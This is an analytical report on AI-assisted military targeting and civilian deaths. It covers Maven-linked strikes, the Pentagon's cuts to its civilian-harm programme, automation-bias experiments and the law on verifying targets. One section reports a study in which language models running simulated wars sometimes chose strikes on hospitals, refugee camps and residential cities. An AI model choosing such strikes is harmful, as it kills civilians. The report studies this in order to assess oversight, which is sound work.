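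To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same period. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can make this comparison. Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but without this information, nobody can show that it increased harm either. For the same reason, there is no public evidence from Somalia to support Palantir's reply that its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

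Repeating the study would now be harder. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The command still publishes the number of strikes.

### Barisha and al-Qaim

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing both friends and blowing off Barakat's right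 arm.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, more than six years after the strike.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, so a test of Maven's detection accuracy would count Barisha as a success. The fatal mistake was treating the people inside as a threat, and the published accounts don't establish whether anything on Maven's display encouraged the commander to do so. Someone investigating the deaths would need to know what the software showed the commander and how much time there was to examine the vehicle by other means.

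In the second case, the United States launched 85 coordinated attacks on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria one night in February 2024, after a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, heard noise overhead and stepped out of his home in al-Qaim, Iraq. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports that a missile destroyed a car beside him and killed him.

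Weeks later, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said AI had helped find targets for the strikes, BNN Bloomberg reported. According to Airwars, the military separately acknowledged two civilian deaths in a quarterly report at the end of 2024, without making clear whether they had occurred in Iraq or Syria. The next annual report listed a man killed by an airstrike in Iraq in early February, according to The Dallas Express.

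Connecting the two statements took a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent. Airwars (2026) reported in March that this appeared to be the first time the US military had acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. But a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. Moore had described the operation as a whole, so AI may or may not have found the target in al-Qaim.

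It is also unclear from the acknowledgement of Al-Rawi's death whether this was a wrong mark. He was probably a bystander, since the missile destroyed the car next to him. If the car was a legitimate target, the error was failing to notice or protect him, but if it wasn't, someone or something had misidentified the car.

### What strike records leave out

The spokesperson's answer is consistent with what commands have to record. The Department of Defense requires them to keep the date, place, type of operation, units involved, results and lessons learned for each operation they assess. They should also add details such as the munition, a description of the target, and whether the target was planned in advance or found during operations. The list has no entry for software, though it is only a minimum and a command could record more. Maven's logs may hold some of the missing information, but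 unless someone connects them to the harm assessments, analysts can't compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't. The Pentagon has also scrapped its civilian harm database, according to Thompson and colleagues.

A yes-or-no entry for AI involvement would soon become useless, because Maven now combines so many sources that nearly every strike may involve AI somewhere. The record would have to specify whether the software proposed the target, ranked it, helped confirm its identity or only displayed a file that people had compiled. It would also have to include the software version and any score or threshold that staff used.

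Even with such records, analysts would need many cases. Suppose strikes on AI-proposed targets caused civilian casualties 1 time in 5, and strikes on comparable targets proposed by people did so 1 time in 7. Analysts would need nearly 700 strikes of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The four years of Somali data contain only 217 strikes in all. The Iran war involved more than enough strikes, but analysts can use only those for which someone has established whether civilians were hurt.

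A higher casualty rate wouldn't prove that the software marked more civilians. It might have proposed more targets in crowded neighbourhoods, where even correct marks put bystanders at risk. To distinguish these explanations, each record would have to name the intended target and, as far as investigators can establish, the people who died. If a dead man turned out to be a civilian carrying a fighter's old phone, staff could find every other entry that the same software had based on a phone number, including entries for people the force had not yet attacked.

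## What official inspections found in the offices meant to catch errors

The Pentagon planned a database that could have held records like these. It was part of the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022), which set out 11 objectives and 133 actions to be completed by the end of September 2025. The department also planned to place specialist staff in its major commands and to open a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train those staff and study past mistakes. By the time the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, the Army had stopped funding the database and most of the staff had gone.

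### What the plan could have caught

Two of the objectives could have caught wrongly marked targets before a strike. Under one, each command would set up a civilian environment team, which might eventually include an intelligence analyst, an expert on the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner. The team would map where civilians live and which buildings and services they depend on, using intelligence, public sources and information from aid organisations. Intelligence officials would also add information about civilians to MIDB, the official target database, which the 2019 warning about the school in Minab never reached.

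The other objective dealt with misidentification. Commands would form red teams, groups of trained staff who work independently of the planners and argue against their assumptions. They would also publish rules on positive identification, stating how certain staff must be of a target's location and function. Staff involved in targeting would train to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to treat new evidence as support for what one already believes.

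These measures work better for buildings than for people. A map of schools and clinics won't show that a man is carrying his brother's old phone. A red team might raise the possibility, and a strict identification rule could require the crew to see the man as well as locate the phone. Neither objective specifically addresses who counts as a militant, so a clerk on an armed group's payroll could still pass every check as one.

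The teams would also have been small, since the department wanted two members at most commands at first and four in the longer term. Spending half an hour on each of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran would take 6,500 hours of work, or about 200 eight-hour days for a team of four. A red team would therefore have had to choose which targets to question, as commanders do when they request vetting.

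Most of the remaining actions would have helped after a strike. Commands were to set up the civilian harm assessment cells that now receive reports of casualties, and follow procedures based partly on the military's investigations of its own accidents. Other actions covered apologies, payments and public statements.

The data platform was mainly for learning from past strikes, but it could have helped prevent later ones. The department wanted it to hold data on operations whether or not anyone had reported harm. Analysts need both kinds of record to learn how strikes that kill civilians differ from those that don't. Command software would also send a "digital footprint" of each operation to the platform. If that software had included Maven, assessors could have looked up what Maven showed staff before a strike. The targeting actions mention AI only once, in a request for a report on technologies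 that might reduce civilian harm.

### The Inspector General's evaluation

In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published an evaluation of how well the department had carried out the plan. Between October 2024 and September 2025, inspectors sent written questions to the commands, military services and intelligence agencies, asked for supporting documents, and assessed all 133 actions. They visited the Center and the Joint Special Operations Command and met nine outside organisations, including Airwars and Human Rights Watch.

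The inspectors checked whether the department had carried out its plan. They did not review individual strikes or target lists, so they could not estimate how many wrong marks the reforms had prevented. They also finished gathering evidence before the war with Iran. The department redacted some passages of the evaluation, and the rest never mentions AI, Maven or automated targeting. The inspectors credited the Pentagon's research office with producing reports under the targeting objective. The plan had called for that office to consider AI, but the evaluation doesn't describe the reports' contents.

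Officials in the Pentagon's policy office refused to let the inspectors observe a meeting of the steering committee that ran the reforms or use the tool that tracked progress. The office also failed to provide the committee's rules.

By February 2025, the inspectors considered seven objectives mostly complete and four partially complete, although an appendix to the evaluation counts six and five. The table shows the appendix's ratings for the five objectives most relevant to finding wrong marks:

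| Objective | Rating in February 2025 | Problems the inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Information about civilians in targeting | Mostly complete | Commands' intelligence products did not include it |
| Misidentification and bias | Partially complete | No common standard of certainty; red team school losing its funding |
| Reporting and data platform | Mostly complete | Platform unusable in testing; Army suspended development |
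| Assessing and investigating harm | Mostly complete | Few commands had practised; staff lacked training |
| Responding to harm | Partially complete | Important guidance still needed updating |

"Mostly complete" is a weaker rating than it sounds. An action was rated mostly complete if more than half of the offices responsible had finished it or were on track to finish, and an objective was rated mostly complete if more than half of its actions were. An objective with ten actions, each assigned to ten offices, could therefore get the rating with only 36 of its 100 tasks on track (six offices on each of six actions) and none finished.

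In July 2025 the inspectors downgraded all 11 objectives to "at risk" because at least one responsible office had stopped work on each. An objective got this rating whether one office had dropped it or all of them had. The inspectors concluded that the department had not fully met any objective by the end of the fiscal year. The first objective was to set up a steering committee, which had not met since December 2024. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that this objective had been complete since that month.

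Some of the delay predated the Trump administration. At least 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, more than two years into a three-year plan. Even then, it assigned some actions simply to "combatant commands".

### Certainty, red teams and the data platform

The inspectors found that the military had no common standard for how sure an officer must be before treating a target as positively identified. The plan had told the Joint Staff to standardise the words for levels of certainty, and the Joint Staff had put common terms into its doctrine. The inspectors objected that doctrine is only advice, and that the Joint Staff had not tied the terms to the decision to attack. The Joint Staff answered that the plan asked only for common terminology in doctrine, which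 is a fair reading of the text. But common terms don't establish how much certainty an attack requires, so two commands could both call a building "probably" a headquarters, and one might attack it while the other waited for more evidence.

The DoD Inspector General's *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting* (2026) covers this problem in more detail and makes two recommendations, but the final version is classified.

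The Army reopened a school for red teams and held its first course in autumn 2023, but later withdrew the money for instructors. The Joint Staff and the Center then began looking into training at the University at Albany. The Joint Special Operations Command went further than most by developing its own training on bias and requiring it before deployments. Commands made slower progress on understanding the civilian environment, and only three of ten could show that they had even partly covered it in their war plans.

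The inspectors gave inconsistent accounts of the data platform. They wrote in the main text that it was on track for first use on 1 October 2025, but in the appendix that user testing had shown it "remained unusable", with serious problems in its interfaces and data management. The Army may have been keeping to its schedule with software that didn't work. Its decision to stop funding the platform ended the project before it had produced a working database. Congress had given the Center nine purposes, and the Center had been counting on the platform for three of them.

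Most commands had set up harm assessment cells by February 2025, but the Joint Staff had not issued the minimum standards the plan called for, such as a list of questions that every assessment should answer. Without these standards, an assessor could establish that a strike had killed a farmer and never ask how the farmer ended up on a target list.

### A possible breach of the law

Much of the work stopped without a formal decision. In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army's leadership each sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposals to close the Center or greatly reduce it. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and DoDI 3000.17, the instruction that governs civilian harm assessments. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center. Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but an official at one command told the inspectors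 that it had given up most of its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. Another command didn't want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

Two federal laws remain in force, one requiring the department to have a policy on civilian casualties and a senior civilian official to oversee compliance with it, and the other requiring the Center. The inspectors concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction, the policy it wrote to satisfy the first law, because it lacked many of the necessary people and tools. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* presents this as a finding that the Pentagon is breaking the law, which is a stronger claim than the inspectors made.

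The inspectors recommended that the Joint Staff work with the Center on sample materials for commands, such as a positive identification policy and training on bias. They also recommended that the policy office produce a plan to comply with both laws, including the staff and tools it would need.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, partially agreed with both recommendations but saw no need for a compliance plan. He argued that the department satisfied the first law because it had appointed the required official, and the second because the Center still had full-time staff. The inspectors answered that the official must also oversee the policy and the Center must carry out the tasks Congress assigned it. The Joint Staff also partially agreed with the recommendation addressed to it but did not explain how it would produce the materials. The inspectors left both recommendations unresolved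 and asked for new responses by 12 June 2026.

In a July letter published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), Democratic lawmakers complained that Colby's review of the Center had been overdue since January. They also asked whether Central Command had completed its own regulation on civilian harm, which was still a draft in February 2025, before attacking Iran.

### Fewer staff and a faster assistant

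The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year, seven civilians and two members of the military. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) covers the fiscal year in which most of these cuts took place. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) described the report before the department released it. Officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab. One said the Center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the 2025 strikes in Yemen.

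The Center also built a prototype AI assistant by adding its data on civilian harm to AskSage, an AI platform the Army already uses. In an Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent. These assessments were probably descriptions of the civilian environment for use during operations, rather than investigations of who had died in a strike.

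A 97 percent reduction would cut a ten-hour task to 18 minutes. The Intercept reports no corresponding figure for accuracy. The Army could measure accuracy by running the assistant on an area where the location of every school and clinic is already known, then counting how many of them the assistant misses and how many military sites it describes as civilian.

Faster checks could still protect people. Before the Iran war, commanders reportedly skipped checks on old intelligence to avoid delaying the target lists, and an 18-minute check is harder to refuse than a ten-hour one. But if the assistant uses the same outdated records as the target file, it will repeat the file's mistakes, and the department has cut many of the specialists who might have noticed them.

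According to The Intercept, the Center also used the military's rapid adoption of Maven to develop a tool that gives commands more information about the civilian environment. A defence official said it provided a "better layer of protection". Planners are more likely to see information on the same screen as the targets than a warning in a separate program, as long as someone keeps the information up to date.

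### The dispute over the cuts

Current and former officials cited in Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) said Hegseth saw the focus on protecting civilians as "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". The Army's acting secretary argued in February 2025 that the programme was redundant. ProPublica reports that other critics similarly say that the laws of war and existing targeting rules already protect civilians, and that more oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly.

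Commands already use vetting, legal review and no-strike lists, but these checks rely heavily on the target's folder and the official database. Civilian environment teams were supposed to bring in outside information, and red teams were supposed to question the folder's contents. Delay is a concern mainly for targets that turn up during the fighting.

Cost was probably a minor consideration in the cuts. Officials told ProPublica, whose article Defense One republished, that the whole programme cost about $80 million a year before the cuts, including $7 million for the Center. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, according to Just Security, although the department had asked to cut the funding.

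Senior commanders wanted to keep more of the programme than Hegseth did. Early in 2025 he gave them three options: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine commanders chose the staff cut, but it was the smallest cut offered, so their choice doesn't show how many would have preferred no cut. Two others, responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations, rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme.

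Central Command also asked to keep its full team of 16, warning in a memo that cuts would make US attacks less efficient because of "an increased risk of target misidentification". In another memo, it credited the programme with making its forces more precise and therefore "more lethal". The commanders' support carries more weight because the specialists' job was partly to question their plans, although commands often defend their own staff.

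Defense One reports that by the start of the Iran war, the programme had shrunk from nearly 200 people to about two dozen, and Central Command's team from 16 to one. Other accounts put the team's original size at ten. ProPublica reported in March that the command had refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. That may be why the command's spokesman denied that only one person did the work.

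Neither side has shown how much the programme reduced misidentification. The department rejected a 2024 recommendation from the Government Accountability Office to set performance goals and measure the plan's effects. A useful measure would have been the number of targets that commands removed or corrected after a challenge from a red team or civilian environment team. Without such figures, the commanders' warnings are informed judgements, and the Army's claim of redundancy is untested.

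Colby has since moved closer to the nine commanders' position. In April 2026 he proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its original size, and moving the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff, which is roughly the option they chose a year earlier. The proposal was still pending when Defense One described it in August.

Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, report that a multinational group met at NATO headquarters in September to discuss protecting civilians in combat. The United States had co-founded the effort but sent no delegation. Officials who take part can learn from each other's mistakes, though taking part doesn't show that a government has become better at catching civilians wrongly marked as targets.

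### Whether the evaluation was too mild

Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of harm assessments, called the evaluation a "whitewash" in The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Bryant, who lost his job after speaking out against the cuts, said the inspectors had ignored a deliberate attempt to shut down the programme. In his view, the Center is now "a shell on paper" with no budget, authority or access to investigations.

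The inspectors did describe the proposals to close the Center and the request to repeal the law behind it. Bryant's criticism is stronger on the scale of the staff losses, because the evaluation refers to "large numbers" of departures from the Center but gives no total. Readers could not learn from it that more than three-quarters of the staff had left.

Just Security raises a concern about the Inspector General's independence, because the administration abruptly dismissed the previous Inspector General and the successor has past ties to the administration. Even so, the inspectors recorded the policy office's refusals and rejected Colby's account of what the law requires. The article's author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, and says that many of the inspectors' findings match the group's research.

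Two days before publishing this evaluation, the DoD Inspector General announced another that will examine targeting directly. In the *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026), inspectors will check whether forces in Latin America and the surrounding waters followed all six phases of the official targeting process. The announcement doesn't mention AI, though the inspectors may change the scope. Even if they find that staff completed every phase, they might still not know whether the targets were correct.

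## Experiments on human and automated checkers

Experimenters can measure how many errors a check catches because they know the right answer to every case. They usually give people a task along with machine advice that is sometimes wrong, then count how often people accept the wrong advice. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

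### How often people accept wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds with partly obscured images. In most of these they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

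Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, so if nearly all the changes followed a contradiction, people who were contradicted changed their answers a little under half the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with moderate knowledge of AI changed most often, at an estimated 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those who knew least and 16 percent for those who knew most.

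These figures include changes for the better. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, about as many as they would have by guessing, and taking advice may be sensible for someone who is guessing.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

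| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 percent figure is low partly because it includes rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. Even 8.3 percent understates how often cadets gave up a right answer, because it includes cadets who had already answered wrongly and had no reason to switch. If both groups were right as often as they were during practice, the cadets abandoned a right answer about 11 percent of the time and the public about 35 percent.

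Military training may explain the gap, but the researchers say they can't prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, although the estimate adjusts for practice scores. The researchers describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Cadets on an introductory course may behave differently from experienced targeting analysts.

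People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and her co-authors cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected its combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Their experiment measures this problem poorly. They report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, but that figure appears to include rounds in which cadets kept an answer because it was already right.

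People deferred more readily in the simulated drone campaign that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. A scripted introduction had warned them that the robot could make mistakes.

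The researchers tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58 percent of their answers in the laboratory and 67 percent online. In the laboratory, accuracy in those cases was 54 percent, compared with 72 percent for all first answers. Online, it was 41 percent, compared with 65 percent. The robot's human appearance had little effect on this, since online participants still reversed 65 percent of their answers when a plain machine disagreed by text. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the agreement was no evidence that they were right.

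In the easier aircraft rounds, the cadets could compare the wings and tail with the guide, while participants in the drone task had only the memory of a symbol shown for less than a second. A reviewer looking at a recent photograph of a building likewise has something to check, but one who sees only a name and a score doesn't, and may defer to the system as often as the people in the drone task did.

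### Why people miss rare errors

The advice in these experiments was wrong about half the time. A targeting system that staff were willing to use would probably be wrong less often, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the best-known demonstration of this effect, in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a particular item. People missed the item 7 percent of the time when it was in half of the images, and 30 percent of the time when it was in 1 percent of them.

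If target reviewers behaved the same way, they would miss 35 of the 500 wrong marks on a list of 1,000 entries. On a list with only ten wrong marks, they would miss three. With better software, reviewers would therefore miss fewer wrong marks in total but catch a smaller share of them.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when an item people are searching for is rare, they can still tell it apart from everything else about as well, but they want more evidence before they report it. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. It may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, a possible sign that weaker results go unpublished. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from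 novices.

The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When the item is rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Target reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory studies may overstate the problem for them. However, if a force records almost everyone it kills as a fighter, its reviewers also get repeated confirmation that they were right, though more slowly, and some of it is false.

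*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to keep people from missing rare items, including slowing their responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which the item was common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planting test cases among the scans did not improve detection over having a second reader.

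More false alarms might be an acceptable tradeoff in targeting. For a fixed site that the force has known about for years, a false alarm leads to another review of the file and perhaps a delay.

### Time pressure, order and confidence

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair was of the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer, and then answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

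Participants changed their verdict in 17.7 percent of cases when they had two seconds to look and in 14.8 percent when they had ten. Time pressure therefore increased reliance on the machine, but the study did not establish that it made people accept more of the machine's mistakes. When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell 44 percent from its initial level after a two-second look and 31 percent after a ten-second look, but this difference could be chance because the system made only two errors at each viewing time.

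The system's advice raised participants' overall accuracy from 65 to 79 percent, still well below the 92 percent that the system achieved alone, because they rejected much of its correct advice. This gap does not by itself justify removing the human check, since overall accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. A reviewer who wrongly removes ten fighters from a target list and rightly removes one civilian makes the list less accurate overall but may save the civilian's life.

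The order of judgement also affects whether people catch an AI's errors. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely defendants were to be guilty. About half gave their judgement before seeing an AI's assessment, and the others saw the assessment first. In the one case where the AI was wrong, 66 percent of those who judged first were right, compared with 37 percent of those who saw the assessment first. In a second experiment with 260 people, judging first again protected against the AI's errors.

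Seeing the AI's answer first helps when the answer is correct. In the first experiment, 63 percent of the people who saw it first got both of the other cases right, compared with 35 percent of those who judged alone.

Judging first also gave only temporary protection. In the case where the AI was wrong, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were right, but only 32 were right after they saw the AI's assessment and had a chance to revise. Few participants in either group fully accepted the wrong assessment after seeing it. Of the 150 participants, 25 did, while 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. A targeting system that stored only final answers would lose many correct first judgements like these. If it stored both answers, a reviewer's change of mind could prompt someone else to check the case.

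None of these experiments displayed a confidence score for each case, though a targeting system might. Horowitz and Kahn varied what they call confidence by describing the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when they read that the adviser was extensively tested, compared with 4.6 percent when they read that it was still being tested. The researchers had set the advice at random in both conditions, so the description did not indicate how accurate the advice was.

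Participants were also more likely to adopt the system's wrong answers when they were unsure of their own. Across all cases in which the system in Hua and colleagues' study was wrong, participants switched to its answer 33 percent of the time when they had said they were guessing, and 6.7 percent of the time when they had said they were definitely right. A displayed score would therefore probably influence unsure reviewers most. It would help them only if it were calibrated, so that about 90 percent of entries with a score of 90 were correct. A score that measures how closely someone's phone records resemble a fighter's, as Lavender's reportedly did, is not a probability of this kind.

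### Language models that choose targets

A force could also have software do the checking. A related benchmark measures whether language models avoid civilian targets when they plan attacks themselves. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled all six fictional nations over 14 turns. Drinkall set equal numbers of conflicts in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

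Each nation chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five were against military targets, five against dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five against civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
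| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Only LLaMA and Gemini showed a statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes. The region made little difference. Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian strike a casualty value based on three past attacks of the same kind, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The models' choices became more harmful as the conflict went on, with the average value per strike rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

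In each simulation, six nations take three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices. LLaMA made 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, about 1.4 percent of its choices, whereas a program choosing from the menu at random would make 42. The models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time, but had many chances to choose one over a long simulation.

Drinkall acknowledges that making half the available options strikes may have encouraged aggression, and did not run the simulation with human planners. All three models are old by late 2026 standards, so their ranking is not a guide to current systems.

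A more basic limit is that the menu labelled every target correctly, so the experiment didn't test whether models can find wrong marks. A model that chose "civilian hospital" had been told what the target was. The target database described the school in Minab as part of a naval base, so a model that never attacks anything labelled as a school could still have selected it. To test a model as a checker, researchers would have to give it a file that wrongly describes a school as a barracks, include some contrary evidence, and count how often it detects the error.

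### When a checker shares the original mistake

There appears to be no published test of software that compares target entries with maps, business listings or new satellite images. Maven can now flag inconsistencies, which is a step toward this kind of checking, but the military has released no results. As with the Army's AI assistant, a test on known sites, including some that had changed use, would measure its accuracy.

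Even a fairly good checker would produce many false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of 13,000 entries are wrong, and the software flags 80 percent of the wrong entries and 5 percent of the right ones. It would flag about 750 entries, of which 104, or about one in seven, would be wrong. Reviewing all the flagged entries at half an hour each would take about 375 hours. Errors would be more common among the flagged entries than in the whole list, so reviewers might miss fewer of them than if they searched the whole list.

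The other 26 wrong marks would not be flagged, and staff might examine unflagged entries less carefully or not at all. Kahn and colleagues call it an error of omission when people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Their experiment couldn't measure this error. Central Command staff risked the same error before the Minab strike if they expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence by itself.

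The 80 percent in this example depends on the checker having evidence that the original system lacked, which it often won't have. If both programs take a building's function from a database that wrongly lists a school as a barracks, both will classify the school as a barracks. If developers train both on records that label civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, both will tend to mark civil defence workers as targets.

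Let *c* be the share of wrong marks that come from shared data, and *m* the share of the other wrong marks that the checker misses. The total share missed is *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*. If 60 percent of wrong marks come from shared data and the checker misses 10 percent of the others, it misses 64 percent. Adding a second checker of the same quality that reads the same data would reduce this only to about 60 percent, even if the two made their other mistakes independently. Replacing the data for some entries could do more than adding any number of such checkers.

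An uninformative check can also be worse than no check. Holbrook's participants became more confident when a robot agreed with them at random. A reviewer might likewise become more confident in a target after a second program repeats the first one's mistake.

New imagery of a building is independent evidence, but the person or program examining it may still be influenced by the file. The analysts who kept revalidating the Minab school apparently began with the description of a naval base. Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that checkers should identify the building before they see how it is labeled in the file. The same precaution might help with language models, but Agudo and colleagues tested only people.

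### Applying the results to real targeting

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another. Identifying aircraft and matching faces are more like recognising a vehicle in drone footage than judging whether someone's calls and movements suggest they belong to an armed group. No experiment described here tests that kind of judgement.

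A machine's wrong answers are likely to influence targeting staff too, because researchers have found this effect with aircraft, faces and criminal cases. Staff are also likely to defer to the machine when unsure, as participants did in both the drone and face-matching tasks. The percentages are much less likely to apply to targeting, because most participants were untrained, worked alone for a few minutes and faced no real consequences. Targeting staff have training, colleagues and legal advisers, and sometimes days to decide, all of which could make them better at catching errors.

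Human checkers also work long shifts. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) tested software that pointed out possible undersea threats. The software did not improve people's detection or classification of threats at times of day when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. A false alarm means reporting a threat that isn't there, which is closer to marking a civilian as a target than to missing a fighter.

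Checkers' orders can matter more than their psychology. Kahn and her co-authors point out that if a military's procedures instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not the person at the screen. The Israeli officers who described 20-second checks said the army no longer required them to look at the raw intelligence. Training them to resist automation bias would have done little good without the evidence and the time to use it.

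## What the law and military directives require

The law also governs how thoroughly staff must check a target before an attack. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Many of its rules still bind all three countries as customary law, meaning practices that states generally follow because they regard them as legally required.

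### Duties before an attack

Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take and is the primary source for Queguiner's survey of them. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Human Rights Watch considers both duties customary law, which would mean they applied to US forces in Iran.

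Several governments have defined "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A crew watching a missile launcher prepare to fire may have only minutes to verify it, while staff planning an attack on a fixed site may have had years. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, argues that the duty to verify targets requires at least reasonably current data.

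Better software could make this duty stricter. If Maven can compare ten years of satellite images in minutes, a commander can hardly argue that the comparison wasn't feasible. Staff cuts could weaken the duty, because fewer analysts can check fewer targets. The treaty doesn't settle whether a government can reduce its duty by making such cuts. But Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and Just Security reads this as a duty that applies throughout planning, not only when a commander approves the strike.

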